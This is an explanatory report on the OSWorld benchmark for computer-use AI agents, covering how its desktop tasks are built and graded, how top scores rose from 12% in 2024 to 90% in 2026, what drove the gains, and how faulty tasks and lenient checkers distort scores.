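# Progress of computer-use AI agents on the OSWorld benchmark

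## How OSWorld tests an agent and computes its score

OSWorld is a benchmark for computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer by reading the screen and issuing mouse, keyboard or code commands. It has 369 everyday desktop tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and an agent's score is the share it completes. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Carnegie Mellon University, Salesforce Research and the University of Waterloo released it in April 2024, and the Hong Kong group, XLANG Lab, maintains it. The best agent in the researchers' first tests scored 12.24%. By 7 August 2026 the top score was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' results table.

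OSWorld's designers wanted to test agents on a live computer, so they give the agent a whole desktop and grade the state of that desktop at the end. As *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out, many earlier benchmarks were collections of recorded demonstrations with no working machine behind them. A grader could only compare an agent's moves with the recorded ones, and so failed agents that took a different but valid route. Other benchmarks ran real software, but only a single kind, such as a web browser or a coding environment.

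### One task from start to finish

A typical OSWorld instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please", the opening example in a review of the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

The task is defined in a small text file which, according to OSWorld's documentation, holds the instruction, the applications involved, a list of set-up commands and the name of the function that will grade the result. Before the agent begins, the test software starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) with Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, and restores it to a saved state. It then copies in the files for the task and opens the presentation in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint. Xie and colleagues deliberately had the agent start in the middle of somebody's work, since people tend to want help at that point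 and not at an empty desktop.

The agent then receives the instruction and a view of the machine. The view is usually a screenshot, 1920 by 1080 pixels by default, that includes the mouse pointer. It can also be the accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons, menus and text fields that an operating system keeps for screen readers and similar aids. The tree gives each element's name and position as text, so a model that cannot process images can still work from it. But a raw tree can run to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads, so the researchers had to remove most of it before any model could use it.

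The agent acts by writing short pieces of Python for pyautogui, a library that moves the mouse and presses keys. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks at that point on the screen, and `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` copies. For the slides, an agent might click the second-to-last thumbnail, hold Shift and click the last, then copy and paste. After each action, it gets a new view of the screen and chooses its next action. It can also issue the special commands WAIT, DONE, and FAIL, the last of which declares the task impossible. The loop ends when the agent issues DONE or FAIL, or runs out of permitted actions.

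The checker, the script that decides whether the agent passed, runs only at this point. For most office tasks, it copies the finished file out of the virtual machine and either compares it with a reference file that the task's author prepared or inspects particular properties of it. The function library includes `compare_pptx_files` for presentations. Some checkers do some preparation first. In one spreadsheet task among the files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, the script brings the spreadsheet window to the front and presses Ctrl+S before it copies any files, so an agent would not be penalized for forgetting to save there.

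The steps an agent takes do not affect its score as long as the final file is correct. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), an extension that lets agents call ready-made software functions as well as click, includes a log of an agent doing the slide task with a more explicit instruction about the order of the copies. The agent counted the slides, issued four duplicate commands although the user wanted two copies, saved the file, and completed the task.

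Other tasks need different evidence, so the benchmark has 134 grading functions. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the agent must delete the cookies Amazon has saved, and the checker searches the browser's cookie store for any that remain from that domain. When the task is to add recipients to a draft email, the checker reads the accessibility tree of the open message window. If the right answer changes from day to day, as with a paper's citation count, a small program fetches the current value during grading. A task can also have several acceptable outcomes, any of which passes.

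### What the tasks are

Eight of the 369 tasks involve Google Drive and may fail to start for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a change of network address. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site allows developers to leave them out, so many published scores are based on 361 tasks. A separate set of 43 Windows tasks is for analysis and does not count towards the score.

Nine computer science students, who all co-wrote the paper, spent about 1,800 hours over three months building the collection. They drew ideas from help forums, tutorials, how-to videos and official guides, and took 84 tasks from older benchmarks. The applications are the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird e-mail program, the VLC media player, the VS Code editor, the GIMP image editor and LibreOffice's spreadsheet, document and presentation programs, plus basic tools such as the file manager and the terminal (the window for typed commands).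 In 101 tasks, or 27.4%, the agent must use several applications; Epoch AI puts the share at about a third.

Thirty tasks, 8.1% of the total, are impossible. Most ask for a feature that the software no longer has or never had, often because a real user thought the feature existed. One such task, given with GIMP open, is "Convert my new raw image into jpeg". The agent passes these tasks only by declaring them infeasible.

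Most OSWorld tasks can be done in fewer than ten actions, according to a count by Abhyankar and colleagues that Epoch AI cites. They counted the fewest clicks, text entries and key presses each task requires. The median is six, which is how many it takes to fill the background layer of an already open image with green. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, marking a pile of multiple-choice English exams and entering the detailed scores in a spreadsheet, needs at least 104.

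### The success rate and the step limit

The checker gives each task a mark, *r*, between 0 and 1. The success rate is the average mark as a percentage:

success rate = 100 × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

where N is 369 or 361. Nearly always the mark is 0 or 1, and the success rate is then simply the percentage of tasks passed. Some checkers do award part marks, though, and traces of them are visible in the 2024 results. The open model Mixtral scored 0.09% on the 101 tasks that span several applications, which works out at less than a tenth of one task. Difficulty carries no weight. The green background counts for exactly as much as the stack of exams, about 0.27 of a percentage point.

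The step limit is the maximum number of actions that an agent may take on one task. Xie and colleagues set it at 15 and judged that enough for most tasks; later runs often allow 50 or 100. The longest tasks are nearly impossible in 15 steps unless the agent puts several movements into one block of code, which pyautogui permits. The limit also matters on short tasks, because an agent that misclicks needs spare actions to notice the mistake and undo it. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on the limit, so success rates are hard to compare without knowing their step limits.

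### The human baseline

For comparison, Xie and colleagues had college students majoring in computer science attempt every task. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. They succeeded on 267 of the 369 tasks, or 72.36%.

People took a median of 111.94 seconds on an OSWorld task, though some tasks took 15 minutes or more. They passed 84.91% of the tasks that took under a minute and 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes, but only 49.57% of those that took longer. In the same study, people also tried 100 tasks from WebArena, an older test confined to websites. They needed a median of 35.38 seconds and succeeded 88% of the time.

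The human baseline measures capable newcomers on a first attempt. A regular GIMP user would presumably do better on the GIMP tasks, and faster; Epoch AI suspects that much of the long tail of completion times comes from people learning unfamiliar programs. The failures are harder to explain because the paper does not break them down by cause. Epoch AI guesses that they came from a mixture of vague instructions, flagging motivation and broken tasks, which suggests that passing the 72% baseline is less clear-cut than it sounds.

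### The first results

The 12.24% score came from GPT-4 using the accessibility tree alone. The lowest score among models with that input was 1.61%. The best score was 5.80% with screenshots alone and 12.17% with both inputs. The researchers also tried drawing numbered boxes around the elements on the screenshot, so that a model could name a number instead of working out coordinates. The best score with this method was 11.77%.

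The table sets GPT-4's result beside the human one.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Impossible ones | Human testers | GPT-4, accessibility tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | 24 | 5 | 75.00% | 20.83% |
| Office (LibreOffice) | 117 | 2 | 71.79% | 3.58% |
| Daily (Chrome, VLC, Thunderbird) | 78 | 7 | 70.51% | 25.64% |
| Professional (VS Code, GIMP) | 49 | 15 | 73.47% | 26.53% |
| Several applications | 101 | 1 | 73.27% | 2.97% |
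| All | 369 | 30 | 72.36% | 12.24% |

People did about equally well everywhere. GPT-4 all but collapsed on office work and on anything that crossed from one application to another.

Xie and colleagues attribute much of the agents' difficulty to inaccurate mouse clicks. These occurred in more than three quarters of a sample of 550 failed attempts by agents built on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The agent often wrote a sensible plan in its code comments but then clicked in the wrong place. It would keep missing, open something irrelevant and use up its steps. This fits the differences in results between input types, because the accessibility tree gives the model coordinates that it would otherwise have to estimate from the screenshot.

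The other weakness was that agents did not know the software. An agent told to reduce the brightness of an image in GIMP did not know which menu to open and tried them at random until it hit the limit. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C. Changes to the screen layout also hurt performance. On 28 tasks where GPT-4V had been doing well, its success rate fell from 50.79% to between 15% and 37% when the window was moved or shrunk, or when other programs cluttered the screen. Agents did best on tasks they could complete with typed commands, such as monitoring the processor for 30 seconds, and people often found those tasks hard.

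Even the low scores may overstate the ability of some of these systems. An agent that immediately issued FAIL on every task would pass the 30 impossible ones and score 8.1%. Of the 26 combinations of model and input in the 2024 study, 21 scored less than that, so for most of them the success rate hardly distinguished a little competence from none. Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents, including Gemini Pro with screenshots, gave up very readily and so passed impossible tasks without having understood them.

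### Kinds of leaderboard entry

A leaderboard score may belong to a single model or to an agent framework, which combines one or more models with additional software. XLANG Lab labels an entry a "general model" if computer use is just one of the things the model can do, and a "specialized model" if its developers trained it specifically for computer use. Either can work as an end-to-end model, looking at the screen and choosing every action itself. In a common type of agent framework, a GPT model plans the work and another model finds where to click on the screen.

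Frameworks and models can also differ in what the developer lets them use. Yutori's copy of the table has columns for the accessibility tree, actions written as code, and "multi-rollout", which means several attempts at the same task. An agent with several attempts can recover from an unlucky run if it has some way to identify the successful one, so its score isn't comparable with one from a single attempt. Intelligence-Indeed Agent leads the full leaderboard with 90.2%. Among models that used neither the tree nor code actions, the leader in August 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0% in one run with one attempt per task and a limit of 100 steps.

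For a verified result, a developer normally gives XLANG Lab the agent's code, and the maintainers run it under uniform settings and publish the action logs. The model behind the agent can stay private. Institutions that the lab calls trusted may instead share their own logs and monitoring data, so "verified" does not always mean that the maintainers ran the test.

A self-reported result comes from the developer's own run, which may include adjustments the developer made. OpenAI disclosed a small one in *CUA eval extra information*, the technical notes to its computer-use evaluations. It had moved Ubuntu's dock, the strip of application icons, from the left side of the screen to the right because that slightly improved performance. In July 2025, XLANG Lab complained about a more serious problem, that people were altering the tasks themselves to get higher scores. That month, it began running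 evaluations centrally and introduced OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark.

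## How fast scores rose, and what raised them

Because OSWorld was revised in July 2025, the table below takes its 2024 scores from the original tasks and its later scores from OSWorld-Verified. One column tracks the best system of any kind, including agent frameworks, and the other tracks end-to-end models. The scores from July 2025 onwards are verified results in Yutori's copy of the maintainers' table. The two from the end of 2024 come from *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), which gave them to participants in a forecasting survey.

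| Date | Best system of any kind | Best end-to-end model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree, 12.24% | Best with screenshots alone, 5.80% |
| End of 2024 | OSCAR with GPT-4o, 24.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), 22.0% |
| July 2025 | Agent S2.5 with o3, 56.0% | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% |
| August 2025 | CoAct-1, 60.8% | – |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts, 69.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% |
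| December 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, ten attempts, 72.6% | – |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5, 74.5% | – |
| March 2026 | – | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7, 83.6% | – |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% | Muse Spark 1.1, 80.7% |
| August 2026 | – | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% |

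The dates since July 2025 are leaderboard dates, and a model may be months older than its date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's version number contains the date 14 May 2025, about ten weeks before the verified leaderboard opened.

The table has no row for early 2025 because the launch scores from those months used different step limits. Steel.dev's *OSWorld* leaderboard (2026), which tracks mostly self-reported scores, lists two comparable ones, both at 50 steps: 32.6% for OpenAI's Operator, launched in January, and 34.5% for Simular's Agent S2 framework running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For late 2024, LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14.9%, seven points below the figure in the table, probably also because of a tighter step limit.

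Agent S3 passed the human baseline in December 2025 by 0.24 percentage points, less than the value of a single task. Two months earlier, a company called TheAGI had reported 76.26% for its OSAgent, but that score is not among the verified results. The 90.2% score still stood on 11 October, when the highest score on Steel.dev's tracker, including anything newer than August 2026, was 86.1%, Alibaba's own figure for its Qwen3.8-Max.

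### Three measures of the pace

The top score rose by about 3.1 percentage points a month from April 2024 to August 2025, and by about 2.5 a month from then until July 2026. Progress slowed by this measure, but it had to slow at some point, since at the earlier pace the top score would have reached 97% by July 2026 and 100% a month later. A rise from 80% to 90% also counts the same as one from 12% to 22%, although it means solving tasks that nearly every earlier agent failed.

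Log-odds avoid the ceiling. For a success rate *p*, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The top score's ratio of passes to failures doubled roughly every four and a half months, from one pass for every seven failures in April 2024 to nine passes for every failure in July 2026. The log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of that ratio, were −1.97 in April 2024, 0.44 in August 2025 and 2.22 in July 2026, a rise of about 0.15 a month in both periods. When a score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve from 0% to 100%, its log-odds rise at a steady rate like this.

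This comparison assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. But an agent that always gives up scores 8.1%, so the true starting point was lower than it looks, and faulty tasks may keep the highest attainable score below 100%. If that maximum were 95%, the same data would show an acceleration, from about 0.16 a month in the first period to about 0.20 in the second.

The third measure is the failure rate. It fell from 88% to 39% over 16 months, a little more than one halving. It then halved about every six months, reaching 10% in just under a year. By this measure, progress sped up a lot. Users probably care most about this number, because somebody has to clean up after each failure. But a 10% failure rate amounts to only about 35 tasks, so a handful of faulty tasks among them would change the result.

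Of the three measures, log-odds seem the fairest for comparing the two periods, but the match at 0.15 a month depends partly on the choice of endpoints. Splitting the first period at the end of 2024 gives a log-odds rise of 0.10 a month before the split and 0.22 after it, or 1.4 points a month and then 5.1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives scores of 24.5% at the start of 2025 and 72.6% at the end, a rise of four points a month.

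The revised tasks arrived just before August 2025, the dividing date. They may not have changed scores much, since OpenAI's computer-use model got 32.6% on the old version and 31.3% on the new one, both at 50 steps. All these rates are for short tasks. When *OSWorld 2.0* came out in June 2026 with much longer tasks, the best agent completed 20.6% of them.

The first and last systems in the record also differ in many ways. GPT-4 could take up to 15 steps and worked from a text description of the screen, while the July 2026 leader could take up to 100 steps and run code. Working out what raised the scores therefore requires comparing pairs of results that share a model.

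### More steps

The simplest change is to let the same agent take more steps. Yutori's copy of the table lists several agents at three different step limits. Jedi, in the last two rows, is a framework that pairs a planning model with a small model trained to find things on the screen.

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
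| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Jedi with GPT-4o | 26.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| Jedi with o3 | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points from the longer limit, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fewer than nine. GPT-4o gained almost nothing. Since most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten actions, the extra steps presumably go on noticing mistakes and undoing them, and the older models were worse at that. (Sonnet 4's small drop at 100 steps comes from single runs and may well be chance.)

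From the oldest of the three Claude models to the newest, scores rose by about 16 points with a limit of 15 steps and by 27 points with a limit of 100. Better models account for most of the 27-point rise, and the ability to make use of more steps accounts for the rest.

### Frameworks

OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% on its own with a limit of 100 steps. With the same limit, it scored 56.0% inside Simular's Agent S2.5 framework. It scored 51.0% with the Jedi framework and 53.1% with GTA1.

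OpenAI built o3 for reasoning, with no particular training in operating a computer. In the Agent S2.5 framework, a planner sets subgoals and revises the plan after each one, while separate specialist models find the right button or piece of text on the screen. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores by category. With Agent S2.5, o3 rose from 17% to 54% on office tasks and from 39% to 75% on professional software, but only from 62.5% to 75% on operating-system tasks, which rely heavily on typed commands. This is what one would expect if o3 already knew roughly what to do and mainly had trouble clicking in the right place.

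Simplifying an agent can also raise its score. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with Agent S2, which scored 48.8% with GPT-5. They removed the "manager" that made plans for a "worker" to carry out, and the score rose to 57.9%. Letting the worker write code raised it to 62.6%, and they called the result Agent S3. The average time per task fell from 39 minutes to 15. They argue that newer models can keep track of a short plan without a separate planner, whose subgoals become outdated.

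Depending on the framework, running Claude Opus 4.5 inside one raised its score by anywhere from nothing to ten points. Anthropic reported 66.3% for the model alone. It scored 66.0% in a single attempt inside Agent S3, 67.1% inside UiPath's Screen Agent, 74.5% inside HIPPO Agent and 76.3% inside VLAA-GUI.

### Code in place of clicks

CoAct-1, the leader in August 2025, got much of its advantage from writing programs. Its Orchestrator, running on o3, looks at the screen and chooses the next subtask. It then assigns the subtask to either a Programmer, running on OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, or a GUI Operator, running on OpenAI's computer-use model.

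The Programmer writes a script in Python or Bash (the command language of the Linux terminal), runs it, reads the output or error message, and tries again if necessary, for up to 20 rounds. The GUI Operator clicks and types for up to 25 steps. When either finishes, another model writes a short summary of what happened. The Orchestrator uses this summary and a new screenshot to pick the next subtask. The system wipes the Programmer's or GUI Operator's memory so that details from one subtask do not clutter the next.

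Suppose an agent has to find every image in a set of nested folders, resize them all and pack the results into one archive. Doing this with the mouse takes many clicks, any of which can go wrong. A script can do it in one action, and the result counts the same.

Song and colleagues tested the parts separately:

| Version of CoAct-1 | Success rate | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code only | 35.7% | 1.14 |
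| Clicking and typing only | 50.7% | 11.20 |
| Both | 60.8% | 10.15 |

On office tasks, the code-only version scored 40.9% and the clicking version 43.5%, but combining the two methods raised the score to 64.8%. Evidently they succeed on different tasks, or on different parts of the same task. On everyday programs such as the browser and the media player, code alone scored only 16.2%.

The Orchestrator seems to have added nearly 20 points, and the Programmer's code another ten. OpenAI's computer-use model scored about 31% when it worked alone with 100 steps, and 50.7% under o3's direction but still without code. The choice of Orchestrator mattered a great deal, since the full system dropped to 43.4% when o4-mini took that role as well.

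### Ten attempts at one task

An agent often passes a task on one try and fails it on the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues took advantage of this variation by having Agent S3 do every task ten times and submit only one of the results. Choosing which result to submit is the hard part, because the agent cannot see the checker's verdict.

Agent S3 first attempts the task independently in ten copies of the same virtual machine, all in the same starting state. Each attempt can take up to 100 steps, and the attempts differ because the model's output varies randomly.

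Next, a model goes through each attempt action by action and describes what changed. For each step, it receives the action, a screenshot from before it and another from three seconds after. For mouse actions, it also receives a marker showing where the pointer acted and an enlarged view of that spot afterwards. This is meant to catch errors such as the agent missing the Save button but continuing as if it had pressed it.

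These notes and the first and last screenshots make up a short account of the attempt. A judge model then compares all ten accounts in a multiple-choice format and picks the attempt it judges to best fulfil the instruction. The checker grades only that attempt.

With GPT-5, single attempts averaged 62.6%, while attempts chosen by comparing them side by side scored 69.9%. In a trial with the weaker GPT-5 Mini, side-by-side comparison worked better than rating each attempt separately. Single attempts averaged 49.8%, those chosen by separate ratings scored 50.4%, and those chosen by comparison scored 60.2%.

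On 159 of the 361 tasks, GPT-5's ten attempts included at least one pass and one failure. The judge picked a passing attempt on 78.4% of these. It follows that at least one attempt passed on about 80% of all tasks, which is the score a perfect judge would have reached. All ten passed on only about 128 tasks, so an agent that had to succeed every time would have scored about 35%. The ordinary success rate of 62.6% doesn't show this gap.

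In December 2025, the team replaced five of the GPT-5 attempts with five from Claude Opus 4.5 and reached 72.6%. Adding more models did not always help. In a test with four attempts per task, one from each of four models, at least one attempt passed on 80.5% of tasks, the highest share of any mixture. But the attempts the judge chose passed on only 68.4%, a lower score than with a mixture of only GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

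A single attempt with GPT-5 cost about $0.72, so ten cost over $7, not counting the note-taking and judging. The method also needs a computer that can be copied and reset. Ten agents working on a real e-mail account or shopping cart would interfere with each other, and the nine attempts that weren't chosen would leave unwanted changes. None of the verified results that have since passed 72.6% used repeated attempts.

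### End-to-end models catch up

In August 2025 the best framework was 17 points ahead of the best end-to-end model. By the end of October the gap had narrowed to seven points, even though the framework had ten attempts at each task and the model had one. In April 2026 an end-to-end model, Holo3, held first place outright for a month. Frameworks have led for most of the time since, and were about four points ahead in August 2026. In the year to August 2026, end-to-end models gained 3.5 points a month (0.17 in log-odds), faster than the overall record rose.

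Frameworks still help, but stronger models gain less from them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a verified score of 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a gain of about nine points, compared with o3's 33. The framework's own contribution may be smaller than that, because Anthropic later reported 78.5% for Sonnet 4.6 after revising its harness, the software that passes screenshots to the model and carries out its actions. Anthropic also retested Claude Mythos Preview with a revised harness, and its score rose from 79.6% to 85.4%. The changes included a repaired zoom tool and a higher limit on text per turn, so "end-to-end" scores also depend on the surrounding software.

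Weaker models can still gain a lot from a framework. *StateAct*, which prioritizes a program's internal state over what is on the screen, raised the score of a model with 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) from 66.9% to 81.1%. The results table lists no underlying model for Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which holds the 90.2% record, so readers can't tell from it how much the framework contributed.

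Developers mostly credit training for improvements in the models themselves. In July 2025, XLANG Lab looked at UI-TARS and OpenCUA, the most successful models with published technical details, and concluded that their success came mainly from large collections of recordings of people using computers. It also thought that general gains in reasoning had helped models that had not been specially trained to use computers.

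More recent accounts put more weight on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a large number of tasks that a program can grade, like those in OSWorld. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes running this training on a large cloud system. After each round, the developers identify the kinds of task where the model is still weak and change both the demonstrations and the practice tasks for the next round. The paper reports that performance grew with the size of the model, the number of tasks and the computing infrastructure, though all three grew together during development.

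Holo3 suggests that a small model can score nearly as well as a much larger one. The French start-up H Company released it in March 2026. The smaller version, which anyone can download, has 35 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active at a time. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) reports a score of 77.8% for this version and 78.85% for one more than three times as large. In runs by OSWorld's maintainers, the smaller version scored 80.4%, eight points above Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same table.

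H Company trained Holo3 on computer-generated examples of navigating software, then used reinforcement learning. Some of the training took place in simulated workplaces, for which coding agents built business websites from scratch and wrote tasks and scripts to check the answers. The company credits the whole pipeline for Holo3's lead over the Qwen3.5 models it started from, and does not separate the effect of each part. A later release, *Holo3.1*, includes versions with as few as 0.8 billion parameters, for use on a person's own computer.

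It is less certain how well such training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. *ComputerSD* (2026) includes an experiment in which a small Qwen model was trained on some categories of OSWorld-Verified task but not others. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, the model's score rose from 40.5% to 48.2% on the trained categories but slipped from 23.0% to 21.6% on the rest. GRPO did raise its score by four points on WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, so the model had learned something that applied beyond the trained categories. With the paper's own method, which adds guidance during the task to the final pass or fail, the model scored 47.5% on the trained categories and 27.5% on the rest.

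## What can distort an OSWorld score

A higher OSWorld score can come from a better agent, but also from an easier test, a lenient checker, practice on the test's own tasks or a lucky run. Other faults push scores down. These effects range from a point or two to more than 40 points for one model.

### The July 2025 revision

Before releasing OSWorld in 2024, XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them.

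Many of the problems came from websites. Some sites began blocking automated visitors, and speedtest.net removed the export feature that one task needed. Other problems came from how tasks were set up. In one task, a script presses the down key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line, and the agent then has to paste a picture at the cursor. If the word processor was still loading when the script ran, the cursor ended up in the wrong place.

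Some checkers were also too narrow. An instruction to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document leaves open what to do with the empty line between them, so the checker should accept either way of handling it. The lab had listed a VS Code task as impossible because it had not thought of installing an extension.

The lab mostly rewrote checkers and left the instructions unchanged, to keep old and new scores comparable. The new checkers accept different shades of a colour and several versions of a finished file, and they ignore dollar signs in currency cells. Most of these fixes should raise scores, because they pass correct work that the old checkers failed.

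Epoch AI objects to the edits to OSWorld's tasks because they can make later agents look better than earlier ones of the same ability. This happens when an edit corrects an error that made a task needlessly hard. The maintainers have kept editing, and had changed roughly another 10% of the instructions by the time of Epoch AI's review.

Two models with scores from before and after the revision give a rough test of the objection:

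| Model | Step limit | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 50 | 32.6% | 31.3% | −1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 28% | 35.6% | +7.6 |

The newer scores come from Yutori's copy of the maintainers' table, and the older ones come from Steel.dev and Codesota, another site that collects benchmark results. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) gives a higher launch score, 38.1%, but with a different step limit. Comparing that figure with 31.3% would make it look as though the revision had made the test much harder.

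Neither comparison isolates the effect of the revision. OpenAI's first score is for the model behind its Operator product and its second is for a developer version, which may differ. The software around Claude may also have changed between runs. Still, the results suggest that the revision changed scores by between zero and eight points. That is small compared with a rise from 12% to 90%, but it matters when comparing scores from before and after mid-2025. For example, a chart in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.6 combines scores on the original and revised tasks, switching to the revised ones at Sonnet 4.5.

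### Faulty tasks and wrong verdicts

Many faults remained after the revision. One Epoch AI reviewer inspected every task, and a second checked a random sample. Based on how often the two agreed, they estimated that about 10% of tasks have serious errors, which they consider normal for an AI benchmark.

Some of these errors lower scores. One user asks for rental cars at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the checker also requires noon on both days, a time the user never mentioned. In another task, the reference answer to a price calculation is 24.93, while Epoch AI gets 25.27. Other errors raise scores. When a user with a spreadsheet at 260% magnification asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit", any lower setting passes, including 10%, which is unreadable.

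*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs recorded as failures on five benchmarks to find out how often the agent was at fault. Two AI models read the actions and screenshots of every run. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

Overall, 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong. For OSWorld-Verified, 10 out of 57 were wrong, or 17.5%. In eight of those runs, the agent had found a valid solution that the checker rejected, and in the other two the task was broken. One task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery.

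With only 57 runs, the true error rate for OSWorld could be from about 10% to 29%. The results also depend on who judged the runs, since one human group found errors in 20.2% of the 104 runs and the other in 13.5%. Because Dong and colleagues looked only at failed runs, they could find scores that were too low but not too high.

If 17.5% of each agent's failures were wrongly marked as failures, a score of 60% would be seven points too low, and a score of 90% would be less than two points too low. But that percentage probably rises as agents improve, because they solve more of the working tasks while still being marked as failing the broken ones.

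An agent can score 90.2% on a benchmark with a 10% error rate because it can pass faulty tasks. At that rate, about 36 of the 361 tasks are faulty, and the leading agent failed only about 35 tasks in total. A lax checker makes passing easier, and an agent might happen to choose noon for the rental car. If exactly 10% of tasks are faulty and the agent passed half of them, it passed about 95% of the sound ones. If it passed all the faulty tasks, it passed about 89% of the sound ones. The maintainers may also have fixed some of the faults since Epoch AI's review.

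OSWorld has little room left to measure progress. An agent whose score rises from 90% to 95% may have become better at using a computer, or better at guessing what the checkers accept. A score close to 100% would be suspicious if reaching it required reproducing wrong reference answers.

Changes to live websites can also distort scores. About 10% of tasks rely on live sites, according to Epoch AI. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend. The checker looks for items at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass. If every task that relies on a live site broke, even a perfect agent would lose about ten points. These changes mostly lower the scores of newer agents, so they cannot explain why scores have risen.

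### Clicking, scripting and guessing

About 15% of tasks require only the terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and Python scripts. A typical example is filling the blank cells of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above.

An OSWorld score overstates an agent's skill with windows and menus, because agents can complete some tasks by writing code instead. CoAct-1 scored ten points higher when it could write code as well as click, which gives some idea of the size of the effect. Excluding agents that have a separate code tool does not fully solve the problem, because an agent can still type commands into a terminal. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, which had no code tool, install two Python packages to fill in a table of contacts.

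For most OSWorld tasks, users seem to care about the result, such as a finished spreadsheet, and not about how the agent produced it. Epoch AI agrees that terminal tasks belong in a broad test of computer use. The method matters more when someone wants to predict how an agent will do outside the benchmark. A company's booking system may have no terminal and no file to edit, in which case the agent has to click.

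Scores also depend on how well an agent guesses what the user meant. One instruction is to align the first text box to the right on one slide, to the centre on the next and to the left on a third. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought it was clear whether this meant the text or the box, and the other did not. On two of the slides, several boxes form a group, so it is also unclear which box is first.

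Ambiguous tasks lower scores, because an agent can interpret a task reasonably and still fail. Epoch AI argues that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, since human testers passed the other 72%. But the testers may have guessed correctly on many unclear tasks, so 28% is better read as an upper limit on the share of tasks they failed because of ambiguity.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades intermediate steps as well as the final result. It has 305 new tasks, each divided into subgoals that the agent must complete in order, with an average of 9.2 per task. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges which subgoals the agent achieved, based on its actions and screenshots. The main score is the share of tasks on which the agent achieved every subgoal that human annotators considered feasible.

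| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.2% | 76.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 28.9% |

(The OSWorld-Verified scores for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are Anthropic's own, as listed by Steel.dev.)

The tasks are also harder, so the grading explains only part of the drop in scores. They involve 3.45 programs on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unusual versions of Linux. Scores fall by five to eight points for the Claude models and by 46 points for MiniMax M3, an open model.

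M3 often missed what it was trying to click. Only 39% of its clicks made progress towards a subgoal, compared with 89% for Opus 5. M3 completed only 10.1% of the tasks with unusual versions of Linux or unfamiliar desktops. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training data for open models includes little from such systems and mostly covers Ubuntu with its standard desktop, which OSWorld also uses. The OSWorld score of a model like M3 is therefore a much weaker guide to its performance on other computers than Claude's score is.

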